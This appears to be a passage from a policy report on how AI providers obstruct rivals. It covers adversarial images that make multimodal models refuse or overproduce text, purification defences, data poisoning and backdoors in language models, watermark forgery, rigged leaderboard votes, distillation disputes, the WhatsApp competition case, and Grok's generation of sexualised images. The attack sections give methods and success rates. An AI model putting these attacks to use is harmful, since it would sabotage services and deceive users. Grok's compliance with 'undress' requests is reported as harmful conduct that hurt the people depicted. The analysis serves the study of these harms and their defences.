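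#### Making a rival's model expensive to run

Altered pictures can also raise a competitor's costs without making its answers wrong. *LingoLoop Attack* (2025) describes pictures that cause an MLLM to keep writing, and each extra word uses computing power. When sent 50 of these pictures, made on an open model, GPT-4o wrote 23 percent more words than it did under an earlier attack of the same kind, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 31 percent more. A provider can limit the damage by capping the length of answers, though a low cap would also cut off long answers that customers want.

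### Defences and their price

A provider can treat every picture before passing it to its model. Shao and colleagues tried adding random noise, which masks the carefully computed changes. They also tried purification, in which a diffusion model adds noise to the picture and then removes it, ideally along with the alteration. The table shows LLaVA-1.5's refusal rates on altered pictures and its accuracy on clean ones.

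| Defence | Refusal rate | Accuracy | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | above 0.90 in most tests | 0.92 | – |
| Random noise | near 0 | about 0.80 | not reported |
| Purification, one step | below 0.20 | 0.82 | 8% |
| Purification, two steps | near 0 | 0.78 | 13% |

They also fine-tuned the model on 50 pairs containing altered pictures, a method called adversarial training. The model still refused about 60 percent of the time on new altered pictures, and its accuracy on clean pictures dropped significantly.

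All these defences work, but the provider has to apply them to every picture, including the vast majority that nobody has altered. Suppose adding noise raises accuracy on altered pictures from 3 to 80 percent but lowers it on clean ones from 92 to 80 percent. The model then gives more correct answers overall only if more than about 13 percent of uploads are altered, so below that share the provider does better to tolerate the attack.

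Better purification changes this calculation. Many purifiers first shrink a picture to fit their diffusion model's input size, which destroys small text. Lin and colleagues tested purification on an open model with 8 billion parameters and found that shrinking lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 percentage points. Purifying the picture in overlapping tiles at its original size lowered accuracy by only 4.0 points. If purification also restored accuracy on altered pictures almost completely, it would be worth a 4-point loss once about 4.5 percent of uploads were altered.

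The 4-point figure depends on purifying the same picture 20 times and taking the model's most common answer. Each copy took 1.4 seconds, so making 20 one after another would take 28 seconds. That would be slow for a chatbot, although a provider could make the copies in parallel at greater expense.

#### When the attacker knows the defence

Attackers can plan around any published defence. In Lin and colleagues' shopping test, the agent had to pick a requested product from five, while the attacker visibly altered the photograph of a wrong one. With purification, the agent's accuracy was 87.5 percent when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 57.5 percent when the attacker accounted for it in computing the changes. With ordinary image compression, accuracy in the same two cases was 40 and 8 percent.

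A stronger version of purification did better against the informed attacker, keeping accuracy at 81 percent, but it lowered accuracy on clean pages by 5.3 points instead of 3.0. Lin and colleagues treat the results against informed attackers as upper limits on how well the defences work, since a more capable attacker might do more damage. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also argues that an attack that breaks one hardened defence can carry over to related ones.

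Tests on closed models show a similar trade-off. In *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (2025), an attack still succeeded on 59 percent of pictures with GPT-4o after the researchers added noise, but on only 4 percent with Claude 3.5. Zhao and colleagues' attack on GPT-4o succeeded 72 percent of the time after light purification and 7 percent after heavy purification. But heavy purification nearly redraws the picture, which could remove details that users want to ask about. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), purification cut another attack's average success rate across eight models from 43 to 26 percent, and compression cut it to 29 percent.

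Sun, Chang and colleagues (2024) compare 15 defences in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on multimodal models. They favour limiting what the whole system may do over trying to make the model harder to fool. For example, requiring a customer's approval before a shopping agent pays would protect the customer if an altered photograph misled the agent. Such limits do little against a saboteur who only wants a chatbot to refuse or give silly answers, since the chatbot needs no special permission to do either.

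### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker publishes material that harms models trained on it. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this on image generators in *Nightshade*. Their altered pictures look normal to people but teach a generator to associate a word with the wrong thing, so that a request for a dog might produce a cat. Fewer than 100 of them were enough to corrupt how Stable Diffusion XL, an open-weight generator, responded to a chosen prompt. So few can be enough because, although a generator may learn from billions of pictures, relatively few of them show any one subject.

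The researchers designed Nightshade to help artists deter companies from taking their work without permission. *LightShed* (2025) describes software that detected pictures altered with Nightshade with 99.98 percent accuracy and could remove much of the alteration. *DP^2-VL* (2026) describes a similar tool for owners of private photographs, which aims to stop models from learning who is in the photographs and how those people are related. Purification, which tries to remove such alterations, noticeably weakens that protection.

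Poisoning can also plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input contains a particular trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant one in language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models trained on more text did not need many more. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a repair for multimodal models. In one test, it cut a backdoor's success rate from 95 percent to zero, while accuracy on clean inputs stayed at about 71 percent. This defence therefore loses far less accuracy than purifying every picture, but the provider first has to suspect a backdoor.

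Anyone whose pictures end up in a model's training data could try to poison the model. A competing provider would gain if a rival's image generator became unreliable on popular subjects, but it would have little control over the result. The rival might filter out the poisoned pictures or not train on them for a year, and other companies might collect them too. The attacker would also have to keep them out of its own training data.

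A provider that records where each picture came from can trace bad results to a website or account. It would then have to work out whether a competitor, an artist or someone else had put the pictures there. Outsiders have much less evidence because providers disclose little about their training data.

### Forged watermarks

If someone can copy a provider's watermark onto other media, the provider may be blamed for a deepfake it had nothing to do with. In *Black-Box Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks for Diffusion Models*, Müller, Lukovnikov and colleagues (2024) needed only one picture with the target's watermark and an unrelated open-weight generator to put that watermark on a real photograph or a newly generated picture.

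The study attacked two published watermarking methods, Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading, which hide the watermark in the random noise a diffusion model starts from. It did not test SynthID, the watermark on Google's Omni clips, so it doesn't show whether someone could forge SynthID.

Anyone with a watermarked picture and a suitable open model could forge the watermark, including a person who wants to hide which generator they used. A competing provider would gain if a deepfake with a forged watermark brought its rival bad publicity or an investigation, but it might also lose, because people who hear about forgeries may stop trusting watermarks in general. A politician could also dismiss a real photograph of misconduct by pointing to an AI watermark that someone had added to it.

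A provider that keeps fingerprints of everything its generator produces can check them against a suspicious picture that carries its watermark. If none match, the watermark is probably forged, but the test is reliable only if fingerprints survive cropping and compression. Outsiders also have to believe the provider's records, since a company whose generator had made a deepfake would have good reason to deny it. Clearing the provider wouldn't identify the forger, because a copied watermark contains no information about who copied it.

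### Rigged votes

A provider can also hurt a rival's sales by lowering the rank of the rival's model in a public ranking. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested vote rigging on about 1.7 million past votes from the site's ranking of text chatbots. Any given model appeared in only about 1 percent of new comparisons, so voting only when the target appeared would have been slow. But the scores depend on one another, so a vote between two other models can also change the target's rank. By rigging these votes as well, the researchers could raise a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. The same approach can lower a model's rank. They ran the attack on stored data, not the live ranking.

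The voter has to recognise the unnamed models. *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025) found image generators much easier to recognise than chatbots, because each generator has a style that simple software can detect.

The scoring formula can be used to estimate how many false votes an attacker would need in video. Suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 comparisons against opponents of equal strength, and an attacker adds 300 false losses. Its share of wins drops to 48.5 percent, and its score falls by about 10 points. That would move the second-placed model to fourth in Arena's December ranking for animating still pictures. If the target appeared in one comparison in ten, the attacker would have to go through about 3,000 comparisons to cast those 300 votes. A company could pay people to do this or write software for it.

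Honest votes gradually dilute the false ones, so the attacker would benefit mainly in the first few weeks after a launch, when a new model has few votes and journalists and customers are looking at the rankings.

The site's operator is in the best position to detect vote rigging. It can see which accounts voted, when, and from which internet addresses, and compare their choices with those of voters it trusts. Requiring a login or limiting the number of votes per person makes rigging harder, but also discourages some honest visitors. Even if the operator finds and deletes the false votes, it may be able to trace them only to a contractor or a group of anonymous accounts. A model's fans could also produce a similar voting pattern without any help from its maker.

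## The public record of providers obstructing one another

Providers have accused each other of copying models, and some openly refuse to sell to competitors. The European Commission has opened cases against Meta and Google over their treatment of rival AI companies. None of the cases below involves a provider planting altered images or poisoned data to damage a rival's model. The lack of such cases is weak evidence that this sabotage has never happened, because a company whose model refused a harmless question about a photograph would probably suspect its own safety training before it suspected a rival.

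The evidence for other conduct varies in strength. Meta itself announced its ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp, and the Commission has provisionally found that the ban broke competition law. Most accusations of copying, however, depend on account records that only the accuser holds.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A company that wanted to copy an MLLM's skill with charts could send it thousands of charts with questions and train its own model on the answers. To copy an image generator, it would train on prompts and the pictures they produced. Providers also distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions, a practice that Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls legitimate.

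Copying doesn't make the original model worse, so it is not interference by itself, but it becomes interference if it overloads the other company's service. In March 2024, Midjourney banned all employees of Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, saying that accounts linked to Stability had tried to collect prompts and pictures in bulk and had caused an outage of about a day. The scraping remains an allegation. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, promised to look into it and said that any disruption was unintentional.

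Most later accusations come from American companies and concern Chinese ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. According to Lawfare, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said in February 2026 that someone had distilled their models. Google described an attack that used 100,000 queries to Gemini, and Anthropic's figures are much larger. Anthropic's February post accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covered a further accusation, against Alibaba, in June. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude* gave a much higher figure for Alibaba.

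| Date in 2026 | Accused by Anthropic | Claimed scale |
|---|---|---|
| February | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges |
| February | Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| February | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges |
| June | Operators linked to Alibaba | 28 million responses |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million training queries |

These counts may overlap, and they are a poor measure of how much each company learned. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples it had produced with its own R1 model, so even a few hundred thousand well-chosen answers can be useful, possibly much more so than a million repetitive ones.

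The February campaigns used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, averaging roughly 700 exchanges each. A busy customer could easily reach that number, so a single account reveals little. Anthropic looked for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods, synchronised traffic and near-identical prompts. It says account data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. The evidence is detailed, but outsiders cannot check it without the underlying records.

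On 8 September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations in a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and called distillation the core of these companies' development. They also said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them.

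The advisory is inconsistent about dates in at least one place. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in August and September 2025, months after R1. Later versions of V3 could have been trained on their outputs, so the general accusation may still be right. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) adds that neither the agencies' disclosures nor Anthropic's show how much distillation contributes to Chinese AI as a whole.

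China's commerce ministry replied that the American charges had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). None of the six companies responded when The Next Web covered the advisory. After the June accusation, Tian Feng, who used to run a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, said in Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026) that distillation was common across the industry and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder". Distillation is common, but that doesn't address the charge of using false accounts to get around a ban.

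#### What the accusations say about images

Little of this material concerns images. Anthropic lists computer vision among the skills that Moonshot tried to copy, along with coding and software tool use. The NSA, CISA and FBI list both Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and Nano Banana, two names for the same Google image generator, among the models Moonshot used. The agencies don't explain what Moonshot, which is known for language models, did with the generated images, but it could have used them to teach a multimodal large language model to read images.

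They also accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 to improve several skills, including "image/character creation". Claude answers in text, so Alibaba could not have copied pictures from it in the way Midjourney described, but it could have asked Claude to write detailed captions, which help an image generator learn to follow prompts. The advisory does not show how much the quality of Alibaba's Wan video models, or of any other Chinese media generator, depends on the outputs of American models.

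#### Whether copies lose their safeguards

Anthropic argues that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, went further in an April 2026 White House memorandum, saying that distillation allows companies to deliberately strip out security protocols (quoted in the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, 2026).

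The copier controls which answers go into the training data. If it collects only answers about charts and computer code, the data will contain no examples of the original model refusing to describe how to undress someone in a photograph, and the new model won't learn to refuse from that data. But its developer can still teach it to refuse later or put a filter in front of it, as with a model trained from scratch. Weak safeguards in a copied model may therefore reflect what its developer chose to spend on safety. To separate this from the effect of copying, a researcher would have to give the same harmful requests to the copied model and to a similar one that the same company trained without copied answers.

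Distillation may also put users' privacy at risk. In a report of 10 September 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot of misusing customer data. Caixin describes the charge as Chinese models leaking their users' data to Claude to get training material. If that is true, people who confided in one company's chatbot were getting answers from another company's model without knowing it. Martindale (2026) reports in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that a related method, buying conversations from third parties, remains hard to stop.

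Copying could either slow development or speed it up. A provider that expects others to copy its next model within months has less to gain from rushing, as in Gan's model, where laboratories slow down once none of them can keep its discoveries to itself. But it also has a shorter lead, and so less time to test before a rival catches up.

### Spoiling the copied answers

Providers can respond to distillation by closing suspicious accounts, but Anthropic says new accounts soon replace them. One network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with ordinary customers' requests. This gives providers a reason to leave an account open and send it answers that are less useful for training.

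The NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers, so that copying brings less benefit. Anthropic wrote in February that it was developing ways to make its outputs less useful for illicit distillation without harming legitimate customers. In March 2026, after the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code, leaked, developers reported finding an option to insert descriptions of nonexistent tools, apparently to confuse anyone training on recorded sessions. The code shows that Anthropic had built this option, but not how often the company used it or whether it damaged any other model.

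These measures are the closest thing in the public record to one provider poisoning another's training data. They differ from the attack that Shan and colleagues demonstrated on image generators because the other company must take the material from the provider's own service. Their stated purpose is to protect property and, in the agencies' case, national security. That purpose is easier to believe if a provider alters answers only for accounts that show strong signs of copying, and stops when the copying stops. A provider that posted poisoned images on public websites could not make the same defence, since anyone might collect them.

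The Next Web objects that every false alarm gives an ordinary customer worse answers, and the customer has no way to know. False alarms could easily outnumber correct detections. Suppose one customer in 1,000 is a distiller, and a detector catches 95 percent of distillers but also flags 1 percent of everyone else. Among 100,000 customers, it would flag 95 distillers and 999 ordinary customers, so more than nine in ten of those given altered answers would have done nothing wrong.

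With an MLLM, the consequences could be serious. Someone who photographs a medicine label and asks for the dose needs either a correct answer or a clear refusal. A provider could reduce the danger by altering only the explanations most useful for training and leaving the final answer intact, but the advisory's short recommendation doesn't discuss this.

### Terms that forbid competing models

Many providers also prohibit distillation in their terms of use. OpenAI forbids customers to use its outputs to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar ban. Such clauses also cover media generators. The licence for FLUX.1 dev, an open-weight image generator from Black Forest Labs, lets people use its images commercially but not to train a competing model.

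Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that these clauses would be hard to enforce in American courts. Their argument starts with copyright. A licence normally permits something the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying a photograph. But American copyright protects human authorship, and most model output has no human author in the legal sense. If nobody owns the copyright in a generated picture, a person who trains on it needs no licence. The model's weights may not qualify for copyright either, since an automated process sets them.

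The provider could still sue for breach of contract, but only against someone who accepted the contract. A startup that collects 50,000 FLUX pictures that users have posted on public websites may never have agreed to any terms. Even a claim against a direct customer could fail, because federal copyright law overrides contract claims that amount to copyright claims. In 2022 a federal appeals court rejected, on this ground, a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms by copying its transcriptions of songs.

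Henderson and Lemley think clauses against competition would be harder to enforce in court than clauses against harmful uses. When they wrote, no provider had sought damages or a court order to enforce its terms, although some had suspended accounts. Their reasoning doesn't protect a company that lies about its identity or breaks into a system, since other laws cover fraud and unauthorised access. They accept that weak terms leave providers with fewer ways to stop misuse, and would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI to prohibit.

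Providers say these clauses protect their investment in training. A clause's scope is a fair guide to its purpose. Banning bulk training on a model's outputs protects that investment, but banning the development of any competing product also restricts customers who have copied nothing, which looks more like an attempt to avoid competition.

Broad terms can also hinder safety work. A company needs thousands of pictures from the leading generators to train a deepfake detector. If it also sells its own generator, its lawyers may worry that collecting those pictures breaches a competing-model clause.

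### Closing a competitor's account

A provider can stop selling to a rival without going to court. In June 2025 Anthropic sharply reduced access to Claude for Windsurf, a coding-tool startup that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. He also said computing power was scarce and Anthropic wanted to keep it for lasting partners.

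Two months later Anthropic cut off OpenAI itself. Anthropic told Wired that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms by using Claude's coding tools before GPT-5 launched. OpenAI replied that companies routinely test one another's models to measure progress and improve safety. Anthropic admitted cutting off access in both cases.

Windsurf's case reveals more about motive. The startup's likely owner had changed, but Anthropic did not accuse it of misusing Claude. If the shortage of computing power had been the only reason, Anthropic would probably have limited customers' access according to how much they used or paid, regardless of who owned them. Kaplan's own remark suggests that competition mattered too. A company may have good business reasons not to supply its main competitor, but the startup's customers still lose a model they had chosen.

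Anthropic also refuses to sell Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, citing national security. A rule based on nationality fits that reason fairly well, because it applies equally to a Chinese bank that doesn't train models, but it also excludes several of Anthropic's strongest competitors.

All these refusals involved a general model that people use largely for text and code. Runway, which resells other companies' image models, faces the same risk. If a supplier withdrew its model, Runway could replace it, but a filmmaker who depended on that model's style might have to leave Runway.

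#### Testing by rivals and outsiders

Competitors can be useful safety testers because they have skilled staff and can afford to run thousands of prompts. A provider can refuse a rival commercial access and still let it look for dangerous behaviour. When Anthropic cut off OpenAI, it said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published results from tests each had run on the other's models.

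The arrangement depends on the goodwill of the company under test, which can also choose the models and the conditions. Independent researchers can fare worse. Midjourney repeatedly banned Reid Southen, an artist who was checking whether its image generator reproduced stills from films, as Southen and Gary Marcus described in IEEE Spectrum in January 2024. Southen was not a competing provider, but a company that can remove anyone who probes its model can use that rule against rivals as easily as critics.

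A provider with a real security concern could limit how fast testers send prompts and ask them to identify themselves. If it instead closed the accounts of people who published embarrassing results, but not those of others who sent just as many prompts, security would be a poor explanation.

### Meta and rival assistants in WhatsApp

Meta's changes to WhatsApp are the best-documented case of a large firm making rivals harder to reach. Teresa Ribera, who heads competition policy at the European Commission, recalled in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026) that until January 2026 people could write to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke inside the app. This access also mattered for multimodal models, since ChatGPT accepted photographs and voice messages there. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had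 used ChatGPT on WhatsApp.

On 15 October 2025 Meta announced new terms that banned other companies' general-purpose assistants from the interface businesses use to connect to WhatsApp. Its own assistant, Meta AI, stayed. The authorities reacted unusually fast:

- The Italian competition authority, which was already investigating Meta AI, imposed interim measures, as described by escadas, in *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures*.
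- The Commission opened its own investigation in December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections in February 2026.
- On 4 March Meta let rivals return for a fee. The Commission answered on 15 April that the fee was in practice the same as a ban, and at that stage PPC Land reports that it extended its case to Italy.
- On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access within five working days, on the terms that had applied before the October announcement.

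The order, described in the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), is only the second of its kind under the EU's current procedural rules. The Commission found "at first sight" that Meta held a dominant position in messaging and was abusing it. This provisional finding allows the Commission to act before finishing its investigation if waiting could cause serious and irreparable harm. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission still has to meet stricter tests to win the main case, including whether access to WhatsApp is indispensable to rival assistants.

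Meta said it would appeal. It complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a paid product for free while European businesses paid for it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified keeping them out, and that its fees had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all of this in its full decision, which it published on 20 October 2026, as summarised in MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*. The order lasts for up to three years while the main investigation, which has no deadline, continues.

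Meta's complaint about cost has some merit, since chatbots can send far more messages than a travel agent confirming a booking, and that adds to server costs. But Meta could cap the number of messages or charge every heavy user what the traffic costs. If Meta charged 5 cents an answer, someone who asked ten questions a day would cost the assistant's provider $15 a month, which no free service could afford. If carrying the messages cost Meta only a tenth of that, the rest of the fee would mainly keep rivals out. Ribera told reporters that rivals could not sustain Meta's actual fee.

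The ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp had no obvious safety purpose, and its effect on safety depends on which assistants it excluded. A parent could no longer choose a rival with stricter rules for children inside WhatsApp, but the ban would also have excluded assistants with weaker rules. The Commission's order protects the choice between assistants regardless of their safeguards.

The case also fits Salop and Scheffman's account of raising rivals' costs. Meta could shut competitors out of a platform their customers already used, without interfering with anyone's model. Because it could do this openly, it avoided the risk of exposure that comes with secretly altering pictures.

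### YouTube videos and skilled staff

Google's advantage is its training data. In June 2025, it confirmed to CNBC that it trains its models on some YouTube videos, and CNBC reported that these models included the video generator Veo 3. YouTube's terms forbid other companies from downloading its videos in bulk. Neal Mohan, YouTube's chief executive, said in April 2024 that training OpenAI's Sora on YouTube videos would clearly violate those terms.

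Google's rivals seem to have broken YouTube's rules to get training videos. In April 2024, the New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to train GPT-4. In July 2024, 404 Media published what it described as an internal Runway spreadsheet of YouTube channels to collect for training. The leaked spreadsheet is stronger evidence than the anonymous accounts, but neither report carries the weight of a court finding.

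On 9 December 2025 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether Google's use of online content for AI breaks competition law. It is looking at two practices. People who upload videos to YouTube must let Google use them without payment, including for training AI, while YouTube's rules bar rival developers from using the same videos. Google also uses text from websites to write AI answers in its search engine, and publishers may be unable to refuse without losing visitors from search. Google said that the complaint risked stifling innovation in a very competitive market. Opening an investigation is not a finding of wrongdoing, and the Commission has no legal deadline for finishing it.

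Since December 2024, YouTube has let creators permit other companies to train on their videos. The setting is off by default, whereas Google gets its own permission with every upload. Google can defend the restriction as protection for creators, but if that were the main aim, it would probably ask them for the same consent before its own video team used their work. It could also offer rivals a practical way to get videos whose creators had agreed.

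Restricting access to data can harm safety indirectly. A startup that has trained on videos it had no right to download has a strong reason to hide its sources. That secrecy prevents outsiders from checking whether the training data contain private footage or sexual images of children. Free access to YouTube would remove one reason for secrecy, but it would let many more companies train on the faces and voices of people who never agreed to such use.

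Companies also hire skilled people away from each other. Tim Brooks, who co-led Sora's development, left OpenAI for Google DeepMind in October 2024. In June 2025, Meta hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, three computer vision specialists, from OpenAI's Zurich office. Such moves can set back a rival's project, but the new employer usually wants the researchers' work, and the researchers choose to leave. Hiring would look like interference only if a company paid people mainly to stop working for a competitor, for instance if it gave them nothing to build.

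## Product launches and their safeguards: case reports

Accounts of particular launches can reveal why a company left out a safeguard, because former employees, lawsuits and regulators sometimes make its internal decisions public. Four questions help to separate pressure from rivals from other causes:

- Did a rival make a move first?
- Did the company or its staff mention rivals when they explained the decision?
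- Which safeguard did the company weaken, delay or leave out?
- Could something else, such as ideology, cost or demand, explain it?

At least one competitor has nearly always released a model within the past few months, so the answer to the first question is usually yes. Statements from inside a company are rarer and more informative.

### Grok's image editor on X

xAI, the maker of Grok, which has since renamed itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, brought image editing to X in stages, according to the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026). From about April 2025, people could ask Grok's public account on X to edit a picture. In July, a new model called Grok Imagine became better at keeping a person's face recognisable. On 23 and 24 December, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including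 those that other people had posted. When someone asked the public account for an edit, the result appeared in the same thread for anyone there to see.

Users began asking Grok to undress women and children in photographs. On 31 December, Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests soared. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that over the next nine days Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

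#### How many of the images were sexualised

Three groups estimated the share. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to find images of women and judge whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, took a random sample. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) covers a slightly earlier period.

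| Study | Images analysed | What it counted | Share | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, from 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | at least 41% | 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 20,000, from 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of men, women or children | 65% | 3.0 million |
| AI Forensics | over 20,000, from 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% | none given |

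CCDH estimated its total by scaling up from a sample of 20,000 images. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised and that Grok made about 4.6 million images in the period. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, about 0.5 percent, which scales up to 23,000 of the 4.6 million. With only 101 such images in the sample, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 19,000 and 28,000.

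The estimates differ mainly because the groups counted different things. In AI Forensics' sample, 81 percent of the images with people in minimal attire showed women. These images of women made up 43 percent of the whole sample, close to the 41 percent in the New York Times analysis. CCDH counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, so its 3 million includes some pictures of consenting adults and probably some of people who don't exist. None of the three groups could tell how many of the people shown had consented. They also looked only at images on X, so they missed images made privately in the Grok app.

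#### What xAI changed

xAI told the Canadian commissioner that it started investigating on 28 December. On 8 January it blocked such requests to the public account and limited the account's image generation to paying users. It said it extended the block to the rest of Grok on 14 January. The commissioner considered more than ten days too slow.

The block on X seems to have worked quite well. In a new sample from 13 and 14 January, AI Forensics found people in minimal attire in close to 10 percent of images, down from over half. A much stronger filter was therefore possible within weeks, although the fall in demand from non-paying users may explain part of the drop.

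The limits were weaker on Grok's app and website, where Conger and colleagues found that people could still generate sexual content in private. X told the commissioner that its measures had cut violations by about half, but the original number is unknown, so it is unclear how many remained. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found explicit AI-generated content still on the platform.

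#### Evidence about the motive

The Washington Post interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI for Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. The article reports that Musk pushed to make Grok more popular after he left government in May 2025, and championed a measure of how many seconds people spent talking to it. Grok ranked dozens of places below ChatGPT in Apple's app rankings, which bothered him. During this push, the company loosened its limits on sexual material. It had told several teams to skip such material when reviewing Grok's output so that the model wouldn't learn to produce it, but it had changed that rule by the summer of 2025.

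From that spring on, one person who worked on the image generator often saw requests to "undress" someone, and estimated that Grok complied about 90 percent of the time. X's safety staff repeatedly warned managers that the tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities. xAI's own safety team, which dealt with major harms such as cyberweapons, had two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens on similar teams.

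Devin Kim, a former engineer, gives a partly different account in a lawsuit over his dismissal. Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026) says that xAI was trying to speed up Grok's development to catch up with competitors when Kim joined in April 2024. After the company released its image model that December, Kim complained that safety had too few resources. He blames co-founder Jimmy Ba, who allegedly preferred releasing an unsafe model to releasing one that performed badly. Kim says Ba ignored Musk's wish for proper safety testing, whereas the Post's sources say Musk himself led the push for users.

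Kim's complaint is mostly about bias and weapons, and he left three months before the editing button appeared. He also has a financial interest in the case, and several of the Post's sources are anonymous. Still, Kim and the sources agree that xAI believed it was behind and put growth ahead of safety. In a November 2026 lawsuit, Virginia's attorney general similarly accuses the company of removing standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product". The state relies heavily on news reports, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026), so its complaint adds little independent evidence about motive.

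Ideology is the strongest alternative explanation. xAI marketed Grok from the start as a chatbot that would answer "spicy" questions other systems reject. In February, months before the push for users that the Post describes, Fortune (2025) reported that Musk presented Grok's weaker guardrails as part of being "maximally truth-seeking". Musk may have wanted a permissive model whether or not it sold well. But he defined that ideology against competitors he considered "woke", and a permissive chatbot was also a way to stand out from them.

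Carelessness probably contributed too. In its privacy assessment, xAI considered sexual exploitation but rated the occasional sexualised deepfake a low risk. It did not assess the public account separately because it saw it as just another way to reach existing features. The company says it never intended to allow such images and blames users who got around its safeguards with innocent-looking words such as "floss".

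The case only partly fits a race to the bottom, because most large AI companies kept strict limits on editing pictures of real people and xAI was not matching a rival's weak filter. xAI was closer to the company in the filter game that drops its filter alone and wins customers. Grok's average daily downloads were 72 percent higher from 1 to 19 January than in the same part of December, though publicity from the scandal may have caused much of that rise. Some rivals were also loosening their rules. David Evan Harris, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, told the Post that companies were dropping their limits on realistic images of real people to show user growth.

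#### Investigations so far

Nearly a year later, the main European cases were still open. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, began investigating X on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). In February it decided that it had no jurisdiction over xAI, the company that made the model, which left only the social network under investigation (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). By October it had narrowed the case to illegal content and complaint handling and was moving towards a decision, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

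The European Commission opened its own investigation in January and had not reached a decision by 3 December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that none of the three annual reports X had filed on the risks of its service assessed Grok.

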